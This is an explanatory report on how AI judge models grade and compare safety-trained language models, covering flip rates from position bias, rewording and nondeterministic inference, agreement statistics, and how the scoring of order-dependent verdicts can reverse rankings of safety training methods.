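# Aggregation rules for inconsistent AI judges and their effect on safety rankings

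## How AI judges compare safety training methods

In AI testing, a judge is a language model that grades or compares the answers of other language models. It receives a written instruction, the user's original request and one or two answers, and it returns a verdict such as "harmful", "safe" or "the first answer is safer". Researchers use judges, among other things, to find out which of several ways of making a model safer works best. Evaluators add up the verdicts into a score for each method and rank the methods by score.

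*HarmBench* (2024), which introduced a standard set of harmful requests for testing models, lists several ways earlier studies graded answers: reading them, searching for set phrases, training a small classifier, or asking GPT-4. The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, who regarded human evaluation as the gold standard but found it exceptionally slow and costly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that human experts would need about $81,981 and 100 days to repeat one set of consistency checks that AI judges can run for very little. The estimate assumes 260 tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, which means reading around the clock for those 100 days. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also attribute the spread of automated grading in safety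 research to cost, and they find little agreement in the field on which judge to use.

A safety training method trains or modifies a model so that it gives fewer harmful answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers train the main model to score well on those predictions. Constitutional AI changes one step by having another AI rank the answers, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in *Deliberative alignment* (2024), teaches a model the text of written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

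To compare two methods cleanly, an evaluator trains one copy of the same model with each method and sends both copies the same prompts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison at OpenAI. One copy went through refusal training, which teaches a model to comply or decline according to what the user seems to intend. The other went through safe-completion training, which multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score to get the reward, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. The rest of the training was the same. The paper also compares two released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, but they differ in much besides their safety training, so a gap between them can't be attributed to the method alone.

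### Grading one answer at a time

A verdict on a single answer, with no other answer in view, is a pointwise verdict. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, describes the usual routine. The evaluator sends potentially harmful requests to a model and collects the answers, and a judge labels each one harmful or not harmful. The headline number is the harmful-response rate:

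harmful-response rate = answers the judge calls harmful ÷ all answers judged

HarmBench's standard text set has 400 requests. If the judge labels 60 answers as harmful for the model trained with method A and 48 for the model trained with method B, the harmful answer rates are 15% and 12%, and B ranks as safer.

Studies differ in how many answers they grade per model. Yuan and colleagues drew four answers from each model for each of roughly 9,000 prompts and graded every answer separately, for about 36,000 verdicts per model. An average can also hide a handful of prompts on which a model fails repeatedly, so *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports an upper quantile of harm per prompt alongside the plain rate.

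In studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, this quantity is called the attack success rate. Developers often report the share of safe responses instead. OpenAI calls this the "safe completion rate" in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Anthropic calls it the "harmless response rate" in its documents about Claude models. OpenAI warns in the system card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change.

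A model that refuses every request has a harmful-response rate of zero but is useless. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) therefore compares attack success with over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, and Beyer and colleagues want evaluators to always report both. They also point out that the usual prompt sets are small. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. This uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts, so it would remain even if the judge never changed its verdict.

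### Choosing between two answers

In the other standard design, the judge gives a pairwise verdict by seeing two answers to the same prompt and picking one. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) describes the form that safety studies commonly use, in which the judge decides whether answer A is safer, answer B is safer, or the two tie. A method's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins over many prompts. If A wins on 45 of 100 prompts, B wins on 35 and the other 20 are ties, A's win rate is 45% counting only outright wins. Evaluators disagree on whether a tie should count as no win, half a win or a whole win.

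A judge can also compare a trained model with its original version instead of a rival method. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its own improved answers to sensitive questions, and its judge compares each new answer with the original model's answer. The judge decides separately which of the two is more helpful and which is more harmful, with ties allowed. *SHARD* then subtracts the percentage of losses from the percentage of wins. Using a fixed baseline lets an evaluator rank many methods without comparing them directly, but the choice of baseline matters. If the original model already answers safely almost everywhere, nearly all the safety comparisons will be ties, and the ranking will depend on the few that are not.

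Pairwise judging needs many more judge calls than pointwise grading. With ten methods and 400 prompts, pointwise grading takes 4,000 calls. Comparing all 45 pairs of methods takes 18,000, or 36,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues note this quadratic growth with the number of methods as the weakness of pairwise judging. They object that pointwise grading may miss small differences, and that absolute scores are likely to drift more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

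Scoring answers separately and comparing them side by side can also produce different rankings. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) notes that a judge might give one answer 5 points and another 4, then prefer the second when it sees them together.

### Three kinds of flip

A flip is a change in a judge's verdict when the answers have stayed the same. Suppose a judge has to pick the safer of two answers to a user who asks how much chocolate is dangerous for a dog. Model A replies with a table of amounts by body weight, while Model B advises keeping all chocolate away from the dog and phoning a vet if it has eaten some.

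The judge picks whichever answer comes first, even when the order of A's table and B's advice is swapped. On a single prompt, this may mean only that the two answers are close. If the judge systematically favors the first or the second answer across many prompts, it has position bias. Pointwise verdicts can't flip this way because there is no second answer to swap.

Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdict even when the intended question stays the same. Asked "Which answer is safer?", the judge picks A, but asked "Which answer is less likely to lead to harm?", it picks B. This could happen with this pair because the table would help both a worried owner and somebody who wanted to poison a dog. Rewording can also change a pointwise verdict on the table alone. Zhang's experiment, for example, tests for this inconsistency with 12 judge prompts, all of which define harm as specific,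 actionable information that enables the harmful behavior. Half the prompts tell the judge to break the answer into separate claims before deciding, and half ask for one overall assessment. Half cast the judge as an experienced safety expert, and half use neutral language. Each of the four combinations comes in three wordings.

An AI judge can give different verdicts when an evaluator sends it the identical call twice, such as "A" the first time and "tie" the second. Language models normally choose each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting the temperature to zero should in theory remove the randomness, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) lists several features of commercial services that may let some back in, including request batching and small rounding differences.

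A flip rate is the share of items, or of repeated calls, on which the verdict flips. Yagubyan counts the calls that differ from the most common verdict. If 50 identical calls on the chocolate question give 36 verdicts for A, 10 for B and 4 ties, the flip rate is 14 out of 50, or 28%. A study of answer order might instead count the pairs whose winner changes when the answers are swapped, and a flip rate of 28% would then mean that the winner changed in 28% of pairs.

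AI judges are inconsistent for different reasons, which need different remedies. Yagubyan separates random instability within a judge from systematic bias, sensitivity to wording and temperature, and disagreement between judge models. Repeating the calls reduces only the effect of random instability. If a judge picks the first answer on 80% of calls for evenly matched pairs, a hundred more calls with answer A listed first will make A's undeserved lead look more certain.

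### Kendall's tau and Cohen's kappa

Researchers often use Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, to measure how much inconsistent judging affects the order of methods. Tau is the number of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score -1. If one judge prompt ranks three methods A, B, C from safest to least safe and another ranks them A, C, B, the rankings agree on the order of A and B and of A and C, but disagree on B and C. Tau is therefore (2 - 1) ÷ 3, or about 0.33.

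Swapping two neighbors lowers tau less in a longer list. Six methods form 15 pairs, so a single swap leaves tau at (14 - 1) ÷ 15, or 0.87. Because tau gives every pair equal weight, it is still 0.87 when the swapped neighbors are the top two and the method ranked safest has changed.

Cohen's kappa compares labels, and it corrects for agreement that would arise by luck. Its formula is

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) ÷ (1 - chance agreement)

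Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges label the same 100 answers. They agree that 5 are harmful and 85 are safe, and each labels 5 answers harmful that the other labels safe. They agree on 90% of the answers. But each labels 10% of the answers harmful, and two judges labeling at random at that rate would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Kappa is (0.90 - 0.82) ÷ (1 - 0.82), or 0.44. The correction matters in safety work because well-trained models give mostly safe answers, so two judges can agree nearly all the time by rarely labeling an answer harmful.

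Kappa does not measure the direction of disagreements. In that example the disagreements cancel, and both judges produce a harmful-response rate of 10%. If the first judge instead labeled all ten disputed answers harmful and the second labeled them all safe, raw agreement would still be 90% and kappa would barely change, to 0.46, but the harmful-response rate would be 15% for the first judge and 5% for the second. The first judge would have greater severity, meaning that it labels an answer harmful more readily.

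### Where evaluators must choose a rule

Evaluators must decide how to handle inconsistent judgments at several points before they can produce a ranking. The first is when a judge sees the same pair of responses in both orders and picks whichever is on top each time. Zheng and colleagues call that a tie, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) allows either a tie or a referral to a human reviewer. An evaluator could also average the scores from the two calls or drop the pair.

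If an evaluator calls an AI judge ten times on one answer and three calls return "harmful", the evaluator can take the majority verdict and record the answer as safe. Recording it as 30% harmful keeps more information. A cautious evaluator might record the answer as harmful if even one call returns "harmful".

Using several judges adds another difficulty, because they may differ in severity as well as in their random errors. Manoranjan and colleagues' main judge had also helped select the training data, so they repeated the comparison with two judges that had not. When judges disagree, researchers must decide whether to give each one an equal vote and whether to adjust a severe judge's verdicts first.

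In the last step, evaluators rank the methods, which they can do by counting wins or by fitting a statistical model that estimates each method's strength. Pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and then no ranking agrees with all three.

The choice of aggregation rule can't change which of two methods looks safer if the lead is larger than the number of inconsistent verdicts. Suppose method A beats method B in both presentation orders on 55 of 100 prompts, B beats A in both orders on 30, and the verdict flips with the order on the other 15. Even if every flipped pair counted as a win for B, A would still lead 55 to 45. But if A won 45 prompts and B won 40, with the same 15 flips, the result could reverse. An evaluator who ran only one order, with a judge that favored the position B was in, could have recorded all 15 as wins for B and put B ahead 55 to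 45.

Comparisons with a fixed baseline are more sensitive to the aggregation rule, because even a rule that treats every flip alike can change the methods' ranking. Suppose method X beats the baseline on 50 of 100 prompts and loses on 50, while method Y wins on 45 and loses on 35, and the judge's verdict flips on the other 20. X leads 50 to 45 if only clear wins count, but Y leads 55 to 50 if each flip counts as half a win.

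## How often verdicts flip, and on which items

Random flips tend to cancel out over many prompts, but a systematic bias shifts the score in one direction. Evaluators therefore need to know what causes the flips and which items they affect before choosing a rule for handling them.

### Preference, bias and noise

A simple model gives each pairwise verdict a margin. The margin is positive when the judge favors the answer in the first position and negative when it favors the second. It has three parts: the judge's real preference for answer A over answer B (q), its bias toward the first position (b), and random noise. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of q but leaves b alone:

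margin with A first = q + b + noise

margin with B first = -q + b + noise

With b = 0.5 and no noise, a judge that prefers A by 0.3 gives the first answer a margin of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.2 when B does. Both margins are positive, so the judge picks the first answer each time and the verdict flips. If it prefers A by 0.9, the margins are 1.4 and -0.4, and A wins in both orders. Bias alone flips exactly the pairs where |q| is smaller than |b|. These are the close pairs, so they are not a random sample of the prompts.

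Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) measured b for three judges in *The Format is the Filter*. They showed each judge 500 pairs of answers in both orders and scored the verdicts from 2 (a strong preference for the first answer) to -2 (a strong preference for the second). Averaging the two margins for a pair gives b, because q cancels. The average b was -0.33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which lean toward the second answer, and 0.89 for a Nemotron model, which leans toward the first. As a check, the researchers also put the same answer in both positions. DeepSeek and Qwen called a tie in more than 95% of these comparisons, and Nemotron in only 42.3%.

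Noise also causes flips. If it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, two identical calls disagree 50% of the time when q + b is 0, 27% of the time when it is 1, and 4% of the time when it is 2. So random flips are also most common on close calls. If a judge is biased toward the first answer, they are most common when the second answer is slightly better, rather than when the two are equally good, because the judge's preference for the better answer then cancels its bias.

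Noise can also change a verdict when the answers swap places, even if the judge has no position bias. A judge that tossed a fair coin would change its winner on half of all swaps, so a rate above 50% is a sign of bias, while a lower rate could come from noise or bias. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the winner changed on 78.8% of pairs for a Gemma judge and 42.1% for a Qwen judge. The study estimates that Gemma picks the first answer about 88% of the time. A judge that did so regardless of content would pick the first answer in both orders on 77.4% of pairs and the second in both orders on 1.4%, so its winner would change on 78.8% of pairs.

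Pairs whose verdicts flipped seem harder to judge. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, which supplies a reference verdict for each pair. With the answers in their original order, the judges agreed with the reference on 60–69% of the pairs that didn't flip but only 47–51% of those that did, about the same as guessing.

### Repeating the identical call

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the 500 coding and mathematics prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark. Yorke ran the whole evaluation three times on the same day, with the same answers and the temperature at zero. In each run, the judge saw every pair in both orders and gave a verdict for each order on a five-point scale from -2 to 2. Yorke averaged the two verdicts and recorded a win for GPT-4.1 mini if the average was positive, a tie if it was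 zero and a loss if it was negative. A flip in this study is any change in this outcome from one run to the next.

GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100 in the three runs, but an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between two runs. Only 2.0% went from a win for one model to a win for the other, and the rest moved into or out of a tie. The scoring rule caused a few of these moves, because it counted an average of half a point as a win, even when the judge had called a tie in one order and only slightly preferred a model in the other. Counting such cases as ties lowered the flip rate to 19.3%.

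Verdicts flipped mostly on close calls. Yorke measured each prompt's margin in a separate run, so that the verdicts used to set the margin were not also counted as flips. Among prompts with a margin of zero, 43.4% changed outcome on a rerun. The rate fell to 33.8% at a margin of 0.5 and 17.6% at a margin of 1, but even at the two largest margins it was about 5%.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each, also at temperature zero. The judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, which they always saw first. Ayyagari's flip rate is the share of all pairs of runs that give different verdicts on an item, averaged over items. A change from a win to a tie counts as much as a full reversal.

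| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard | Flip rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | run not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

These averages combine many stable items with a few very unstable ones. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, a random pair of runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The judges differed mainly in how many items they gave inconsistent verdicts on, and on those items their runs disagreed at similar rates.

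Flip rates from different studies are hard to compare because the definitions differ. If ten runs on one item give seven wins and three losses, Ayyagari's flip rate, the share of pairs of runs that disagree, is 47% (21 of 45). Yagubyan's rate, the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict, is 30%. A study that counts items with at least one change would count this item as unstable, and adding runs could raise the study's total but never lower it.

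Differing definitions explain only part of the gap between Yorke's 21.2% and Ayyagari's rates of under 10%. Yorke deliberately chose two models with nearly equal scores, so many prompts were close calls, and each outcome depended on two judge calls instead of one. The judge also wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When Yorke told it to return only a label, 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun. But with Arena-Hard's usual criteria, the label-only instructions also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. The additional ties may account for some of the extra stability, since a judge that always returned a tie would never change its verdict.

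### Why temperature zero does not make verdicts repeatable

At temperature zero a model always takes the next token with the highest score, but the scores can change slightly. Computers round sums, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that commercial providers process requests from many users together in a batch, and that their chips add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch.

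Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem mainly to batch size, which varies with the provider's traffic. It rejects an older explanation that the problem comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies batch size as the largest source. A judge's verdict can therefore change because other customers are sending more requests. Ayyagari suspects that differences in hardware and in the routing of requests inside a model also contribute, but did not test the causes.

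Changing the batch size is most likely to change the top-ranked token when two tokens have almost the same score. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a very small Qwen model on the same text, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top-ranked token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 changes were among the 4.3% of steps where the top two tokens' scores were less than 0.05 apart. Repeating the run at the same batch size changed no tokens.

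A single different token can change the reasoning that follows, and a longer text has more chances for this to happen. At 0.19% a step, and if steps are independent, a judge that wrote 300 tokens before its verdict would change at least one token on about 43% of calls, compared with 0.19% for a judge that returned a one-token label. Most changed tokens would not affect the verdict, but the difference may help explain why Yorke's label-only judge was so much more repeatable.

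Providers could remove this source of randomness by making their chips add numbers in the same order for every batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines did this and got identical output from 1,000 runs of one model. The first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut that loss to about 34%. Evaluators who run an open model on their own machines may not need the fix. Yorke cites work by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty that found no variation at temperature zero in judges run locally.

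Temperature still strongly affects how often verdicts flip. Earlier studies cited in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature doesn't remove a judge's systematic bias, though. In an audit of AI essay graders, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that harsh graders stayed harsh at temperatures between 0 and 0.7, and that each grader's average score moved by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale.

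### Reordering the answers

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced a set of consistency tests called SAGE. It first had three small judges compare 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. A pair counted as inconsistent if the judge preferred a different answer in each order, or preferred one answer in one order and declared a tie in the other. The inconsistency rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

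They then tested 13 judges on an easy set and a hard set. For each question in the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote one answer each. In the hard set, a single model wrote all six. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave inconsistent verdicts on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 22.1% and 57.3%. On the safety questions alone, they were 10.0% and 26.8% for Gemini, and 23.0% and 58.1% for Llama.

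The hard set is probably the better guide for research on safety training. In the best-controlled experiments, both answers come from copies of one model, so they are probably more alike than answers from six unrelated models. If so, these experiments will also produce many flips.

People were also inconsistent on these pairs, 14.5% of the time on the easy set and 33.2% on the hard set. But the researchers showed the two orders of each pair to different people, so the human figures include disagreement between individuals. The figures for AI judges mix position bias with random noise, because the judges ran at their default temperatures and the researchers did not subtract the rate at which verdicts flip when the same prompt is repeated.

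In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) also found that the quality gap between answers strongly affects how often the winner changes. But their evidence is partly circular, because they estimated the gap from the judges' own win rates and counted each inconsistent pair as a tie. Ties pull the two models' scores together, so a judge with many inconsistent pairs would make the models look evenly matched even if they were not. SAGE avoids this by choosing the source of the answers in advance.

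A judge can be almost perfectly consistent across repeated calls and still have a strong position bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 was by far the most repeatable judge in Ayyagari's study. *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare text summaries in both orders and found 908 comparisons in which the order affected its verdict. It chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of them, and the first in both orders in only one. Ayyagari also swapped the order for Haiku on 80 prompts, and the same model won overall in both orders. The two models in that test clearly differed in strength, so Haiku's preference between them may have outweighed its position bias.

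### Rewording and translation

Rewording the instructions can flip pointwise verdicts, much as changing the order of the answers can flip pairwise ones. One can picture the judge as comparing an answer's harmfulness with a threshold, which the rewording can raise or lower.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions along with a written safety policy, then label the actions safe or unsafe. The researchers rewrote the policy in three ways that should not matter: they changed the sentence structure, used synonyms, or moved the exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same meaning. To separate the effect of wording from noise, the study subtracts the flip rate of identical calls:

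excess flip rate = share of verdicts that differ between the two wordings - share of pairs of identical runs that differ

| Judge | Identical runs that differ | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 6.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 9.1 points |
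| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | -0.8 points | -0.8 points |

Subtracting the flip rate on identical reruns from the flip rate on rewrites estimates the effect of wording. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts differed on about 8% of rewrites, but they differed on nearly as many identical reruns, so the wording had little measurable effect. Haiku's verdicts differed on only about 4% of rewrites, but almost all of those flips came from the wording. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest and newest judge, showed no more flips on rewrites than on identical reruns, though its verdicts still varied between reruns.

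Rewording flipped verdicts on clear cases as well as hard ones. In one of the study's datasets, each record has a human label under a strict reading of the rules and another under a lenient reading, and the researchers called a case clear when the two agreed. On clear cases, the four smaller judges had excess flip rates of 2.7 to 6.5 points, excluding replies the researchers could not parse. Clear cases with an equivalent rewrite accounted for 18% to 43% of all flips. The share would probably be larger in ordinary use, because the researchers made half their sample ambiguous, while only about 10% of the full dataset is. These flips are consistent with the margin model, since a case that people find clear may still be a close call for the judge, but they mean that human reviewers can't reliably guess which verdicts will flip.

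Rewording can also push verdicts in one direction. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and audit dates, 2.5–10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. A shift like this can change which of two methods ranks as safer, even if the judge uses the same instructions for both. Suppose 5% of method A's answers are plainly harmful and another 10% are borderline, while method B has 8% and 2%. If the judge passes the borderline answers, A looks safer, with 5% judged harmful against B's 8%, but if it fails them, A's rate rises to 15% and B's only to 10%.

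Translating an answer also shouldn't change whether it is safe. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges answer six yes-or-no questions about each of 356 answers, including whether it was safe. Of the 356 answers, 300 involved automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 involved violence, crime and similar subjects. They translated everything from English into five other languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. They report the percentage of matching verdicts and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement like Cohen's kappa but can compare more than two sets of labels.

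The match rate and alpha can differ widely. When the judge Command-A decided whether the advice answers were safe, its verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. It gave almost every answer the same label, so a high match rate was nearly inevitable, and the few exceptions rarely carried over from one language to another. GPT-4o-mini gave every answer the same label, so its verdicts matched 100% of the time and its alpha can't be calculated. For the other judges, alpha on this question was at most 0.58. On violence and crime it ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, so the judges were generally more consistent about overt harm than about risky advice.

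Besides language, these mismatches could come from running the judges at default temperature or from machine translation changing an answer's meaning. Tests on ten edited English versions of each advice answer gave similar results on the safety question. However, some of those edits made an endorsement stronger or weaker, which could be a good reason for a different verdict.

### When a stable average is enough

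Yorke's scores barely moved because the flips nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, with 56 moving toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, those two counts would typically differ by about 10, the square root of 105, and they differed by 7.

Cancellation works less well on small test sets, because the number of flips grows in proportion to the number of prompts but the typical gap grows only with the square root of that number. A gap of 10 is about 2% of Yorke's prompts. With 50 prompts and the same flip rate, the typical gap would be about 3, or more than 6% of the set.

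Random flips may therefore do little harm to a comparison of two models on hundreds of prompts. In Ayyagari's study, no model switched between beating the reference answer overall and losing to it in any rerun. Rankings of models with close scores are less stable. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on which three models were best between 51% and 62% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini placed 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in Yorke's three runs, because several others had almost the same score.

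A stable average can also hide the effect of new instructions. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, the average score fell by only half a point, but 26.9% of outcomes changed. That was 6.7 percentage points more than would change on average from rerunning the judge with the same instructions, old or new.

Individual verdicts matter most when someone acts on them one at a time. Developers use pairwise verdicts as training data, where an unstable verdict becomes a label that another run might not have produced. A reviewer may also use a judge to decide whether one answer is dangerous enough to delay a release, and an opposite flip on another prompt would not correct a mistake in that decision. Repeating the call makes a single verdict more dependable, but Yagubyan needed an average of 11 trials for a majority vote to reliably match the result of 50 trials.

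When nearly all answers are safe, random judging errors inflate the reported rate of harmful answers, because there are far more safe answers to mislabel than harmful ones. Suppose 10 of a model's 400 answers are harmful and the judge mislabels a random 2% of all answers. On average, it will label about 8 safe answers harmful and miss almost none of the harmful ones, so the reported rate will be about 4.4% instead of 2.5%. Rerunning the judge will give about the same wrong figure. If a rival method's true rate is 5%, its reported rate will be about 6.8%. The ranking is still correct, but a method that halved the number of harmful answers will appear to have cut it by only about a third.

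## Scoring a pair whose verdict changes with answer order

When a judge compares a method's answers with a rival's in both orders and must pick a winner each time, the method can win in both orders (a win), lose in both (a loss), or win in one and lose in the other (a flip). Let w, l and f be the numbers of wins, losses and flips among n pairs. Evaluators agree on how to score wins and losses but not flips, and how they score flips can decide which method ranks first.

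### Four formulas, two opposite rankings

Suppose an evaluator compares each of two safety training methods with the same original model on 100 prompts. Method A has 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 flips. Method B has 62 wins, 30 losses and 8 flips.

| Win rate | Formula | Method A | Method B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-tie | (w + f/2) ÷ n | 0.60 | 0.66 | B |
| Discard | w ÷ (w + l) | 0.75 | 0.67 | A |
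| Strict | w ÷ n | 0.30 | 0.62 | B |
| Win-tie | (w + f) ÷ n | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |

The formulas disagree because the methods have very different flip rates. Let d be a method's net lead, (w - l) ÷ n, and let r be its flip rate, f ÷ n. Since w, l and f add up to n, every win rate depends only on d and r:

half-tie = 1/2 + d/2

discard = 1/2 + d/(2(1 - r))

strict = 1/2 + d/2 - r/2

win-tie = 1/2 + d/2 + r/2

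If two methods have the same flip rate, all four formulas rank the one with the larger net lead first, so a reversal requires different flip rates. A has a net lead of 0.20 and a flip rate of 0.60, while B has a net lead of 0.32 and a flip rate of 0.08. The half-tie rate depends only on the net lead. The strict rate is the half-tie rate minus half the flip rate, and the win-tie rate is the half-tie rate plus half the flip rate. The discard rate divides the net lead by the share of pairs that didn't flip, which increases A's lead to 0.50 but B's only to 0.35. This division also enlarges deficits, so a method with 10 wins, 30 losses and 60 flips would have a half-tie rate of 0.40 but a discard rate of 0.25.

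Some studies report wins minus losses, as Manoranjan and colleagues did for *SHARD*. This score equals d, so it always ranks methods in the same order as the half-tie rate.

Flip rates can easily differ between methods, because judges flip more often on close pairs and some methods change the original model more than others. In the extreme case, a method changes nothing and both answers are identical on every prompt. A judge that always picks the first answer would then flip on every pair, giving the method a strict win rate of 0, a half-tie rate of 0.5, a win-tie rate of 1 and an undefined discard rate.

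The strict rate suits an evaluator who wants to credit a new method only for improvements that hold when the answers are swapped. But a low score can mean either that the method often loses or that the judge's verdict often flips. Method A's 0.30 looks poor, yet it won three times as many pairs as it lost. The win-tie rate suits a different question, such as whether a model is at least as helpful after safety training as before. But a flip is weak evidence that two answers are equally good, and a more biased judge produces more flips, so a method's win-tie rate can rise simply because the judge is worse.

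The discard rate has the advantage of using only consistent verdicts. Its main drawback in a comparison with a baseline is that it scores each method on different prompts. Method A's 0.75 comes from 40 prompts and method B's 0.67 from 92, and A's 40 may be unusually easy to judge. The half-tie rate keeps all the prompts and treats the two sides alike, but it pulls the score toward 0.5 whenever the judge flips on a pair where one answer is better.

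### What the flips could hide

Using each formula is equivalent to assuming that an unbiased judge would have counted a certain share of the flipped pairs as wins. That share is zero for the strict rate, half for the half-tie rate, and all for the win-tie rate. For the discard rate, it is the same as the share of wins among the other pairs. For method A, that means 45 of the 60 flips would have been wins, and (30 + 45) ÷ 100 is again 0.75.

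If the consistent verdicts are correct, a method's true win rate on these prompts must therefore lie between two bounds:

w ÷ n ≤ true win rate ≤ (w + f) ÷ n

The distance between the bounds is the flip rate. The bounds are 0.30 and 0.90 for method A and 0.62 and 0.70 for method B. B beats the original model on most of the prompts even at its lower bound, while A may or may not. We can't tell from the verdicts which method is better, because B's whole range lies inside A's. If half of B's flips are really wins, A is better only if more than 36 of its 60 flips are.

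An evaluator who runs only one answer order can report either bound by accident. If position bias decides every pair whose verdict would flip, the evaluator reports the win-tie rate when the bias favors the new method and the strict rate when it favors the baseline.

The bounds cover only the uncertainty from flips. Method B's lower bound of 0.62 also has a standard error of about 0.05, because it comes from 100 prompts. The judge can also be wrong when its verdict is the same in both orders.

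The earlier model of a judge's margin gives some idea of which assumption is most realistic. Suppose the judge's real preferences between a method and the baseline follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, and there is no random noise. An unbiased judge would prefer the method on 61.8% of prompts. Position bias changes the four win rates as follows:

| Position bias | Flip rate | Half-tie | Discard | Strict | Win-tie |
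|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 61.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| 0.5 | 36.7% | 60.4% | 66.5% | 42.1% | 78.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.1% | 57.3% | 71.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% |

The half-tie rate understates the method's advantage and the discard rate overstates it, because the better method wins close pairs less often than clear ones, but still slightly more than half the time. The half-tie rate is closest to the true figure at both levels of bias. However, real preferences may not follow a bell curve, and the flipped pairs could favor either method. *Will the Judge Flip?* found that judges' original verdicts on flipped pairs were about as accurate as guessing. This is a reason to distrust those verdicts, but it does not show that each method deserved to win half of the pairs.

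### A reversal in published results

*Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (Huang and Galatolo, 2026) reports results with the same kind of reversal. The paper studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The standard version, which the paper calls FO-DPO, needs a lot of memory to calculate each update to the model. The new version, CA-ZODPO, saves memory by nudging the model's weights and estimating from the results which way to move them.

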